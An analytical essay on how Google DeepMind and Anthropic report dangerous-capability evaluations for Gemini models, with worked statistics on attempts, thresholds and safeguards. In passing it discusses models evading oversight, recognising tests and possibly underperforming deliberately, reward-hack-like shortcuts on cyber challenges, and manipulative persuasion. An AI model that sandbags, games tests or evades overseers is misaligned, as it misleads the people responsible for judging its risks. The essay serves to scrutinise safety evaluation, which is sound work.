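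Anthropic recognised a version of this problem in the Opus 4 card. It asked its models questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, and Opus 4 scored 0.45, about the same as Sonnet 3.7's 0.41. Anthropic treated this as only weak evidence of safety because repeated comparisons with the previous model can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which small changes add up to crossing an important line without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz wrote of Mythos 5.2 that the frog "continues to boil".

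*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a partial remedy. Developers would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines but add warning levels between them, defined by how far a model removes particular obstacles to building a weapon. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have a similar purpose, and the zone between 50% and 80% on Anthropic's virology tasks worked similarly. Developers could publish a feasibility score that would prompt further testing, say 5 out of 10. That would not catch a sudden jump either, but it would answer Mowshowitz's question about the number and show readers how much room was left.

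## Gemini 3 Pro: what the number of attempts lets a reader calculate

Anthropic's published cut-offs let readers judge how close Claude Opus 4 came to a level that would concern the company. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro gave no cut-offs, but it did give the number of attempts the model got at its hacking challenges. A reader can use that number to calculate how rare a success the tests might have missed. The same arithmetic shows that a model credited with solving 11 of 12 hard challenges might still fail in most of its attempts.

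How much a reader can calculate depends on the type of risk. In its Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gives counts and the number of attempts for cyber attacks, and a chart with confidence intervals for machine learning research. For manipulation, it gives a comparison without the base rate. It supports its verdict on chemical and biological weapons mostly with written descriptions.

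### The chance of at least one success

Because one successful attempt is enough to solve a challenge, a model's score tends to rise with the number of attempts even if the model stays the same. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

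A similar calculation works for challenges that the model never solved. If all *k* attempts failed, *p* is probably low, but it need not be zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of *k* failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*k* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

95% upper bound on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

For large *k*, this is roughly 3/*k*.

In the main text of the report, Google DeepMind says only that it ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. An appendix gives the number for each model, which was 75 for Gemini 3 Pro.

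| Model | Attempts per challenge | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 1% | Upper bound on *p* if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 models (fewest attempts) | 10 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, hard challenges | 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% | 1.5% |

If a model solves a challenge in 1% of attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and will usually solve it at least once in 200. With Gemini 3 Pro's 75 attempts, the odds are about even. Its 75 failures on the one hard challenge it never solved therefore don't prove that it can't solve it, and its true success rate there could be anything up to about 4%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

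Both formulas assume that attempts at a challenge are independent and equally likely to succeed. This could be wrong if the attempts share a fault. For example, if a test environment is broken or lacks a necessary tool, all 75 attempts will fail for the same reason, and the last 74 failures add almost no information to the first. Google's checks of sample transcripts make such a fault less likely but don't rule it out.

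The upper bound also applies only to the model as Google set it up. Better scaffolding could raise *p*, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection that tests cannot establish the limit of a model's ability still applies. Real attackers have a further advantage because they can learn from a failed attempt or give the model a hint before the next one.

Google's software also allowed the model up to five retries when it produced an invalid command. These retries corrected errors within a single step and did not count as new attempts at the challenge.

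### What "11 of 12" leaves open

A challenge that Gemini 3 Pro solved in one attempt out of 75 counts the same as one it solved every time. If all 12 hard challenges were equally difficult, a success rate of 3.3% per attempt would be enough to solve 11 of them on average.

| Attempts per challenge | Challenges a model with a 3.3% success rate would solve, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 of 12 |
| 10 | 3.4 of 12 |
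| 75 | 11 of 12 |
| 200 | 12 of 12 |

The real challenges surely differ in difficulty, and Gemini 3 Pro may have solved some of them easily. The published count cannot settle this.

The difference matters because Google DeepMind wants the results to indicate how much the model would reduce an attacker's costs on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs an average of 1/*p* attempts per success, which is two if *p* is 50% and 75 if it is 1 in 75. The computing cost of a success would differ by a factor of almost 40, and so would the time spent if the attempts ran one after another. Google must have recorded the number of successes to score the test, so it could have reported that number by adding one column to a table.

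Google reports that the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, so Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many. It cautions that the comparison is not strict because Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts, longer step limits and better tools. The point about attempts contradicts Google's own figures for its most recent models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200, and Gemini 3 Pro had fewer than either.

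The count may therefore understate the improvement. If Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six equally difficult challenges with 100 attempts at each, its success rate per attempt was about 0.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 3.3% would be almost five times as high.

Part of the gain could come from tools, because only Gemini 3 Pro had web search, which could help with a task such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro also had a longer step limit, which Google does not specify, while the other models were limited to 40 steps per attempt. Google chose to measure the newest model as well as it could instead of keeping the conditions constant. That is the right priority for a safety verdict, but it means that a reader cannot separate the model's improvement from the effects of its tools and longer limit.

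An earlier result shows that a raw count can mislead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, fewer than the 6 that Google later reported for the Gemini 2.5 models. But Deep Think had 50 attempts at each challenge, and under the same assumption of equal difficulty, its success rate per attempt would have been about 0.8%, slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google had also made a few of the challenges harder before it tested Deep Think.

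Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the challenges through unintended shortcuts. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3*, argues that the shortcuts are "more rather than less troubling", because the model had in effect hacked the test itself. This seems right as a point about ability, since much of what a skilled attacker does is find an easier way in than the designer expected.

### Zero out of 13

Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the cyber CCL because it completed none of the 13 simulated attacks. A single attack might require the model to study a target, exploit a vulnerability, map the network behind it and then exploit a second weakness.

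Google DeepMind describes these results as preliminary and does not separately state how many attempts the model got. If it was again 75 per challenge, all 975 attempts failed, and the model's average success rate across the 13 challenges was probably below 0.3%. That would be strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro, with Google's tools, could carry out such an attack by itself only very rarely.

An all-or-nothing score can hide a lot of progress, however. Consider an attack with four stages, in which a model has the same independent chance of completing each one:

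| Chance of completing each stage | Chance of completing the attack in one attempt | Chance of at least one complete attack in 75 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 99% |

A model that became twice as reliable at each stage would go from usually failing this challenge to almost always solving it. The score could therefore stay at or near zero for several releases and then rise abruptly. Google did not publish the number of stages completed, which would be a better early warning than the number of whole attacks completed.

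The cyber CCL also concerns uplift, which a test of unaided attacks measures only indirectly, because a person working with the model could take over where it gets stuck. In the Deep Think card, Google warned that an older set of autonomous hacking tests could not rule out that the model had reached the uplift threshold, because people might get significant help in phases of an attack that the tests did not cover. The 13 new challenges close that gap by covering all seven types of attack chain that Google considers important, but they do not test a model working with a skilled person.

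Mowshowitz concluded that Gemini 3 probably did provide substantial uplift for cyber attacks and that Google was playing this down. He objected that after the model passed the old test, Google relied on a new one that it had not shown to anyone. His conclusion rested partly on Anthropic's recent reports about cyber attacks, which are more general evidence than a measurement of Gemini 3. But his objection to the evidence holds, because there is very little description of the method behind the count of zero out of 13, on which the verdict depends, and a fairly full one for the count of 11 out of 12.

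### Machine learning research: the best of 16 runs

The number of attempts also affects Gemini 3 Pro's scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. For the other five, it modelled a budget of 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts.

Google actually ran each task 24 times and used a method called bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results already collected:

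1. Draw 16 scores at random from the 24 runs. The same run can come up more than once.
2. Keep the best of the 16.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of those best scores.

Taking the best score is reasonable when a model has access to each solution's score, because the model or its user can then keep the best solution. Google DeepMind used the average score for one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, because the model does not have access to its scores there and so could not choose between its solutions.

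A best-of-16 score can make a model look much more reliable than it is. By the same formula as in the hacking tests, a model that beats the human solution in only 10% of its runs has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

By the same formula, the best of the 24 runs appears in about half of all draws (1 − (23/24)¹⁶ is 49%), so the top of each interval is the best run Google observed. About 2% of draws miss all five of the best runs, so the bottom is roughly the fifth-best run. A wide interval means that the score depends heavily on a few lucky runs. The interval can't extend above the best run, so it doesn't account for the chance that a 25th run would have beaten all the others.

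Google DeepMind wrote that the model's overall score was "substantially below" the alert threshold, without giving the score or the threshold. Three months later, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next version, gave Gemini 3 Pro's average score as 1.04, on a scale where 1 is the human reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in its Deep Think mode and was still below the alert threshold.

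If Google kept the same threshold, that threshold must be above 1.27. A reader can also work out that Gemini 3 Pro was, on average, slightly ahead of the human solutions when Google described it as far from causing an alert. This is consistent with Google's earlier argument that AI systems should reach human level early on such short tasks, but it would still surprise many people who read only "substantially below". Because Google has not published an upper limit for the threshold, nobody outside Google can tell how far above 1.27 it is.

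Mowshowitz, who criticised much of the report, accepted this verdict. He noted that Gemini 3 Pro beat the human solution on two of the five tasks, though it had two hours and the person had eight. That comparison favours the model too much, because most of its scores are the best of 16 two-hour attempts, which total 32 hours of work.

### Manipulation: a ratio without a base rate

Google recruited the 610 UK participants in its manipulation study through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read the flashcards.

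The researchers asked participants to rate their opinion on a numerical scale before and after. They also measured behaviour by asking whether participants would donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

Google expressed the models' advantage over the flashcards as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, the highest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro was 3.6. The practical size of that advantage depends on how many people the flashcards persuaded, which Google did not report.

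| If the flashcards persuaded | An odds ratio of 3.6 means the model persuaded | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 29% | 19 percentage points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 percentage points |

Mowshowitz complained about this omission. He pointed out that the research Google based its study on had published baseline figures, and he suspected that Google did not want readers to know how persuasive the model was. The omission prevents readers from judging the size of the effect, but it is not in itself evidence of the motive he suspected.

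The study found no significant difference in persuasive power between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was too small to rule out a modest increase. If Google divided the 421 chatbot users equally between the two models, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points for an outcome near 50%, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of five points.

Mowshowitz also criticised the design for giving the chatbot an instruction to persuade and a set of manipulative techniques at the same time, so the study could not show how much the techniques contributed.

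In a separate automated test, Google measured how often the models tried to manipulate people, whether or not they succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. Google said it had seen no sign that the increase made the model more effective, and that the model's results did not come near the alert threshold. It did not report the frequencies or the threshold's value.

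### Biology and chemistry: a verdict in words

Google concludes that Gemini 3 Pro gives accurate and "occasionally actionable" information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but "generally fails" to provide instructions that are new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources.

Of the tests behind this verdict, only the multiple-choice ones have scores. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on the LAB-Bench tests of laboratory biology, especially in planning genetic experiments. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test did not change significantly. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, high scores on such tests do little to settle the verdict.

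For its other evidence, Google DeepMind gives findings without counts:

- **Open-ended questions.** The answers were mostly accurate, but they added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need. The main benefit was saving time.
- **Attack scenarios.** Experts divided each scenario into stages and summarised what a person could find online for each one. They then tried to get something better from the model, and found minimal uplift. Answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was new.
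- **Outside tests on chemistry and biology.** The model saved time for technically trained users. For people with less training it was of little use, and sometimes made things worse.
- **Outside tests on radiological and nuclear risks.** The testers rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.

Google also considered Panoplia Laboratories' trial with novices.

These findings are consistent with each other and give a reader much more information than a bare verdict. But "occasionally actionable" could describe a model that gives an actionable answer to one question in five or to one in 500. Google does not give the number of open-ended questions, scenarios or experts. In the Deep Think card three months earlier, it did disclose that eight internal and seven external experts took part in a similar exercise.

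The words "generally fails" also imply a different standard from the one used in the cyber tests, where a single success in 75 attempts counts as ability. If Google had applied that rule to biology, an occasional complete and accurate answer would also have counted.

The difference makes sense because an attacker who asks for 75 exploits can test them on a computer and keep the one that works. Someone who asks for 75 laboratory protocols cannot tell which is right without expertise or a lot of laboratory work, and the people this threshold concerns are likely to lack both the expertise and the means to do that work. In biology, then, the share of correct answers probably matters more than whether the model can ever produce one.

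Google also considers consistency when it tests whether a model could evade human oversight. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model could reliably solve, but according to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, it stayed below the alert threshold because its performance on the other challenges was inconsistent. Consistency is a reasonable criterion here too, because a model that tries to deceive its overseers may get caught the first time it fails.

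These arguments support a verdict based on reliability, but they also make the missing numbers more important, because a reader needs to know what share of the answers was usable. Mowshowitz thought Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge of laboratory work, and he doubted that the company had a good plan for noticing when a model began to acquire it. One way to notice would be to publish the rate of complete and correct answers and track it from one model to the next.

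### How a new definition can change a verdict

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro did not cross it in November. Experts who tried to plan attacks with Deep Think estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

Google rewrote the CCL between the two assessments. The Deep Think card quotes the old definition, and the new one comes from the framework that Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

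| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A low-resourced actor | Low- to medium-resourced actors |
| What the model does | Significantly assists with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses | Provides uplift in "reference scenarios" |
| What follows | A substantial increase in the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

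The new definition covers more attackers, which by itself would make the CCL easier to reach. The larger change is that the definition is now based on expected harm instead of ability. Expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much damage a successful attack does.

Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Most people would call that tenfold increase substantial. If one such attacker makes an attempt every ten years, the model adds 0.009 successful attacks per decade, or about one every 1,100 years. The expected toll is nine additional deaths per decade if each successful attack kills 1,000 people, and 9,000 if each kills a million. The same model could plausibly fall on either side of a "severe" threshold, depending on estimates unrelated to its test results. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain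 given the lack of historical and empirical data".

Expected harm is still worth measuring. A threshold based on ability alone may require costly safeguards against an attack that hardly anyone would attempt. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new definitions are meant to single out the most critical threats, which suggests that Google intended to raise the threshold, at least in some respects.

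It is unclear why the two models received different verdicts. The new definition may be the reason, or the scenarios or experts may have changed. Gemini 3 Pro may also have been less helpful to attackers than Deep Think, which used more computation on each answer. The multiple-choice results don't suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable, since it beat Deep Think on planning genetic experiments and did about as well in virology. Google also reported in the Gemini 3 Pro model card that safety framework tests of the model in its own Deep Think mode gave consistent results, which makes the difference in computation a less likely explanation.

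Google could have resolved the question by assessing both models against both definitions. If Gemini 3 Pro had also stayed below the old alert threshold, readers would have known that the revision made no difference. Without that assessment, they cannot tell whether the risk fell or Google raised the threshold.

Google also rewrote the cyber CCL, but Gemini 3 Pro still crossed the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. After the new biology verdict, Google kept its safeguards as a precaution, but the verdict changed what the company had to do. Before releasing Deep Think, Google wrote an internal safety case for its safeguards against these weapons, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it. Under the September framework, a model that has reached no CCL does not need a safety case.

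Google has since made it easier to move an alert threshold. The September 2025 framework mentioned adjusting one if rapid progress made the safety buffer inadequate, which suggests moving it so that the warning comes earlier. The April 2026 version added the option of resetting a threshold that a model has already crossed.

The April version also adds a lower "tracked capability level" for these weapons, which covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". A commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this because it starts some risk management before a model reaches a CCL. The new level may restore some of the early caution that a higher CCL removes, but a reader comparing verdicts from 2025 and 2026 now has to check which of three frameworks applied.

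### What readers cannot check

The Gemini 3 Pro report leaves out some numbers that Google has, along with some details about who did the testing and on what.

- **The alert thresholds.** Neither the report nor the September 2025 framework gives a numerical value for any of them. Only the one for RE-Bench has a known lower limit, thanks to the later card.
- **The successes behind each solved challenge.** Google reports whether the model solved a challenge but not how often.
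- **The harder cyber challenges.** The number of attempts and the stages completed are both missing.
- **The outside testers.** Google does not name them or publish their reports, so readers have only its summary of what they found.
- **The effect of changes to the model.** Google ran its full set of biology and chemistry tests on what it calls a "similar earlier version". The tests of evading oversight and all of the outside testing also used an earlier version. The main cyber, machine learning and manipulation results are for the final one.

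Google concluded from general capability tests that the final version was not materially different from the earlier version that had been tested, but it did not publish the comparison or say how large a difference would have counted as material. It also ran some limited extra tests on weapons as a precaution. Testing an earlier version is often unavoidable, because outside groups need weeks for their tests and developers keep changing a model until its release.

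These gaps affect more than one model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the Gemini 3 Pro results because Flash was the less capable model. Google then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in full, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) uses those results to conclude that Gemini 3.5 Flash was also unlikely to reach any CCL.

In November 2025, Google said it hoped to publish more about the harder cyber challenges. It later ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold. It reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber attacks than Gemini 3 Pro, and that both newer models remained below the CCL. Neither model's card gives the number of challenges solved, so a reader in May 2026 could not tell whether the score on whole attacks was still zero.

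## Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon: short verdict tables beside long reports

Google's cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave verdicts on cyber attacks but not the number of challenges the models solved. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card, published in August 2026, has exact figures for almost everything a customer might want to compare, but none for dangerous capabilities. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon with a safety report of more than 90 pages. By then, Google no longer claimed that its newest model lacked the most worrying biological and cyber capabilities, and instead argued that its safeguards made the release acceptable.

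### Exact scores for customers, verdicts in words for dangers

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists results on 18 commercial benchmarks, most to a tenth of a percentage point, beside the scores of the previous Flash model and of rivals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It reports scores of 65.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 48.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks.

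Further down, a table gives seven verdicts under the Frontier Safety Framework, all "not reached" and none with a score. In the two-sentence cyber verdict, Google reports that the model reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and that the company continues to apply safeguards. The two CCLs on speeding up and automating AI research share one short explanation.

The Gemini 3.7 Flash card contains biology scores only in its commercial table. The model scored 82.1% on LABBench2, up from 76.1% for its predecessor. LABBench2 is apparently a successor to the LAB-Bench tests that Google used in its weapons assessments of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Google presents the new score as evidence of skill at biology research and does not connect it with the weapons verdict.

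Google improved on its earlier practice by testing Gemini 3.7 Flash itself. It had based its verdicts for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on tests of larger Pro models, reasoning that a Flash model is less capable than an assessed Pro model. That reasoning would not have held in every area for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached alert thresholds for both cyber attacks and weapons and was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at recognising its own situation.

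### One row of the table

The longest row in the table covers the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google writes that it can rule out the CCL "with reasonable confidence". Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model got modestly more than they could have found on the web. Some of them obtained accurate, actionable information on every step in both scenarios Google tested. Google therefore judged that the model had reached the alert threshold. It placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

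This is more candid than most verdicts, and a reader can follow the reasoning. But almost every step depends on a quantity the card doesn't report.

| Wording in the card | What a reader would need |
|---|---|
| "modest capability uplift over web baselines" | Scores with the web alone and with the model, on the same scale |
| "a subset of experts" | How many experts succeeded, out of how many |
| "modest average red-teaming scores" | The average, the spread and the score that would have counted as reaching the CCL |
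| "explicit expert steering" | How much help the experts gave, and how often the model failed without it |
| "reached the alert threshold" | The value of the threshold, or the rule for deciding |
| "reasonable confidence" | A probability, or the result that would have removed the confidence |

The average is the most important of these. Suppose ten experts each receive a score from 0 to 10 for their plan. If all ten score 4, the model gives everyone the same limited help. If three score 9 and seven score 2, the average is still about 4, but the model has most of the dangerous information and will provide it to a user who asks in the right way. Google's description sounds closer to the second case, where the average depends more on the experts' skill at questioning the model than on what the model knows.

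The need for expert steering is a reasonable defence, since this CCL concerns attackers with few or moderate resources, who may not know what to ask. Evidence from such people would strengthen it, but the row mentions only experts. The defence also weakens if successful prompts circulate, because someone can copy a prompt without the knowledge needed to write it.

Nine months earlier, Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "generally fails" to give complete and detailed enough instructions for such attacks. Some experts got complete and accurate help from Gemini 3.7 Flash, but both models have the same verdict in the table, "CCL not reached".

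Google DeepMind links to a separate Gemini 3.7 Frontier Safety Framework Report at the end of the card. It promises "full results" in such reports and summaries in the cards on its frontier safety page, so the missing numbers belong in the report. The report may still omit them, since the Gemini 3 Pro report left out similar numbers for its biology verdict. Google gave the number of experts for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so there is no obvious security reason to leave it out of a card.

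Splitting the evidence across documents also makes more work for the reader. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for training data, known limitations and the approach to content safety. Someone checking the weapons verdict needs the card, the linked report and the framework that defines the levels. Those who read only the card, probably most readers, have to trust Google's qualitative description of the evidence.

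### Tracked capability levels

Two of the seven verdicts concern tracked capability levels (TCLs), the lower tier that Google added to its framework in April 2026. A TCL is a level of dangerous ability in its own right, for less serious harm than a CCL. It differs from an alert threshold, which also sits below a CCL but only gives warning of it.

| | What it marks | What follows when a model reaches it |
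|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may be approaching a CCL | Closer assessment |
| Tracked capability level | The model could contribute to "significant" harm | An assessment and safeguards in proportion to that harm |
| Critical capability level | The model could contribute to "severe" harm | The full process for severe risks, with a higher standard of security |

Google has set only two TCLs, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness is its understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. Cyber attacks and manipulation have no TCL, so the framework still has no level between the alert threshold and the CCL in those areas.

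*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, finds the new tier's definitions unclear. The weapons TCL and CCL differ only in that one refers to significant harm and the other to severe harm, and Google does not explain how to tell them apart. The stealth level applies when a model's abilities mean that human control "cannot be ruled out as being significantly undermined". The commentary calls this notably vague, says Google does not indicate which tests would decide it, and considers it arguably the most important TCL to get right.

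Gemini 3.7 Flash shows why the weapons definitions matter. Google ruled out the TCL "with reasonable confidence" because the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete "priority harm journeys". In the next row, Google reported that some experts obtained accurate and actionable information across the full journey in both scenarios. The model therefore set off an alert for being close to the severe-harm level, even though Google was reasonably confident that it was below the level for lesser harm.

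These statements may be compatible. Google may have tested the TCL with different scenarios, or meant that the model could not complete the journey without an expert steering it. But if the TCL is simply an easier version of the CCL, a model that comes near the CCL should already have passed the TCL or be close to passing it. The card does not include the scenarios for either level, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right.

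Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise a test environment but could not get around the restrictions on it, so the model remained below the TCL for stealth. This finding matters for the other rows because several verdicts depend partly on what the model failed to do, and a model that recognises tests might underperform deliberately. Google does not discuss this possibility in the card.

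### Gemini 4 Argon: a verdict that no longer claims absence

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30. The next day, Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that trusted cyber defenders would get the model first, without its cyber guardrails. Everyone else got access on October 13, when Kavukcuoglu announced the general release and Google published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

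Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached its biological and cyber CCLs. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 simulated cyberattacks. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 attacks in its set, compared with five for the previous generation. The sets differ in size, so the first result may not be strictly comparable with the later ones, but performance clearly improved.

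Google has not published a cut-off for this test. If it judged the model that scored five to be below the cyber CCL, as it did Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then any cut-off lies between five completed attacks, which did not change the verdict, and 12, which did. The score rose from zero to the maximum within about eleven months, during which the cards for those three models gave no count. Publishing the count each time would have shown readers how quickly the score was rising.

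A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and the next model can't score higher even if it is more capable. As with Gemini 3 Pro's solved challenges, the count alone also doesn't show whether the model succeeded nearly every time or only once in many attempts.

Google treated a score of zero as confirmation that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL, but it did not treat a score of 12 out of 12 as proof that Gemini 4 Argon had reached it. This is somewhat reasonable, because the CCL concerns severe harm in the real world, and a model that can break into a simulated network may still fail against a defended one. The wording makes little difference to the safeguards, since Google also applies them after a "cannot rule out" verdict. But it complicates comparisons between companies, because another developer might declare its threshold reached on the same evidence.

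### Elicitation and underperformance in the long report

The layout of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives some idea of how much attention each part of the evidence received. A general section on elicitation takes about a page. The chapters on cyber attacks and manipulation each have a further section on it, but the chapter on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons has no such heading. That chapter has a section of less than a page on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". None of the misuse chapters has a heading for the number of attempts, so readers must look for it in the individual assessments.

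Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance could have undermined the verdict that Gemini 3 Pro lacked a capability, but they matter much less for a verdict of "cannot rule out". Gemini 4 Argon had no failures on the simulated attacks, so underperformance could not have lowered its results there.

The same problems remain serious wherever Google still bases its case on the absence of a capability. In two headings on AI research, Google states that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. If the model performed below its real ability on research tasks, these findings would look better supported than they are, so details of elicitation matter most here. In assessing whether humans could lose control of the model, Google usefully devotes about three pages to "key assumptions", which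 gives critics something specific to challenge.

### From the strength of the tests to the strength of the safeguards

To judge a developer's claim that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to find the capability. Once the developer concedes that the model may have the capability, readers need to know whether attackers can get past the safeguards and use it. Each kind of detail that mattered for capability tests has a counterpart for safeguards.

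| Detail | If the developer claims the capability is absent | If the developer relies on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How often did the model succeed at dangerous tasks? | How often did harmful requests get through? |
| Baseline | How well do experts or earlier models do? | What does the same model do with its safeguards off? |
| Elicitation | How hard did testers try to bring out the ability? | How skilled were the people attacking the safeguards, and how long did they have? |
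| Attempts | How many tries did the model get? | How many tries can an attacker make before losing access? |
| Version | Was this the released model? | Was this the exact set of filters used at launch? |

A reader can answer few of these questions from a single refusal rate. If safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and each request is independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chances, but a company can lower those chances by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests. The safety argument should therefore cover monitoring as well as filters, and Google's report has a section on post-launch monitoring and account enforcement.

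Google divides its tests of the safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse into coverage and robustness against attack. Coverage normally means the share of targeted requests that the safeguards catch, while robustness means how well they hold up against people trying to get past them. The difference matters because a filter can recognise every plainly worded harmful request and still miss the same requests in disguise.

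The robustness section is about four pages long, with roughly one page on cyber attack results and one on chemical and biological harm. Google's case for releasing the model depends heavily on those two pages. They could be enough if they include the number of attackers, the hours they spent and the worst thing they obtained.

Safeguards are also easier to change than a model's underlying abilities. Developers can adjust a filter after launch, so a published result may describe protections that have since been strengthened or weakened. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before launch to confirm this.

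Safeguards may also differ between users. For the defenders who received Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, Google relies on vetting them and monitoring their use. Tests of the public version don't measure how well this vetting and monitoring work. The report covers trusted access, including the Fairwind Program, in about two pages. Readers would want to know how many organisations have access, how Google checks them, and what happens if someone steals a defender's account.

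The April 2026 framework has five steps: identifying a risk, assessing it before safeguards, reducing it, assessing what remains, and deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The argument for earlier Gemini models mostly ended at the second step, but the argument for Gemini 4 Argon depends on the last three. The GovAI commentary finds that the framework does not specify who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that Google promises to involve outside parties only "as needed".

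### Page counts and the missing Gemini 3.5 report

Google DeepMind published a model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, according to its *Model cards* index. In an exchange that July, commentators compared safety documents by page count and complained that Google had published no report on Gemini 3.5, which is wrong if they meant a model card.

It has more force if it refers to a separate safety report. A version of Google's frontier safety page that already lists the April 2026 framework has a report only for Gemini 3 Pro. The page may have been out of date, so this is inconclusive, but it fits with how Google assessed Gemini 3.5 Flash.

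| Model | Date of card in Google's index | Basis of the verdict on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Its own tests, in a separate report |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 17, 2025 | The Gemini 3 Pro results |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | Its own tests |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | The Gemini 3.1 Pro results and extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | Its own tests, with a link to a separate report |
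| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | Its own tests, in a separate report |

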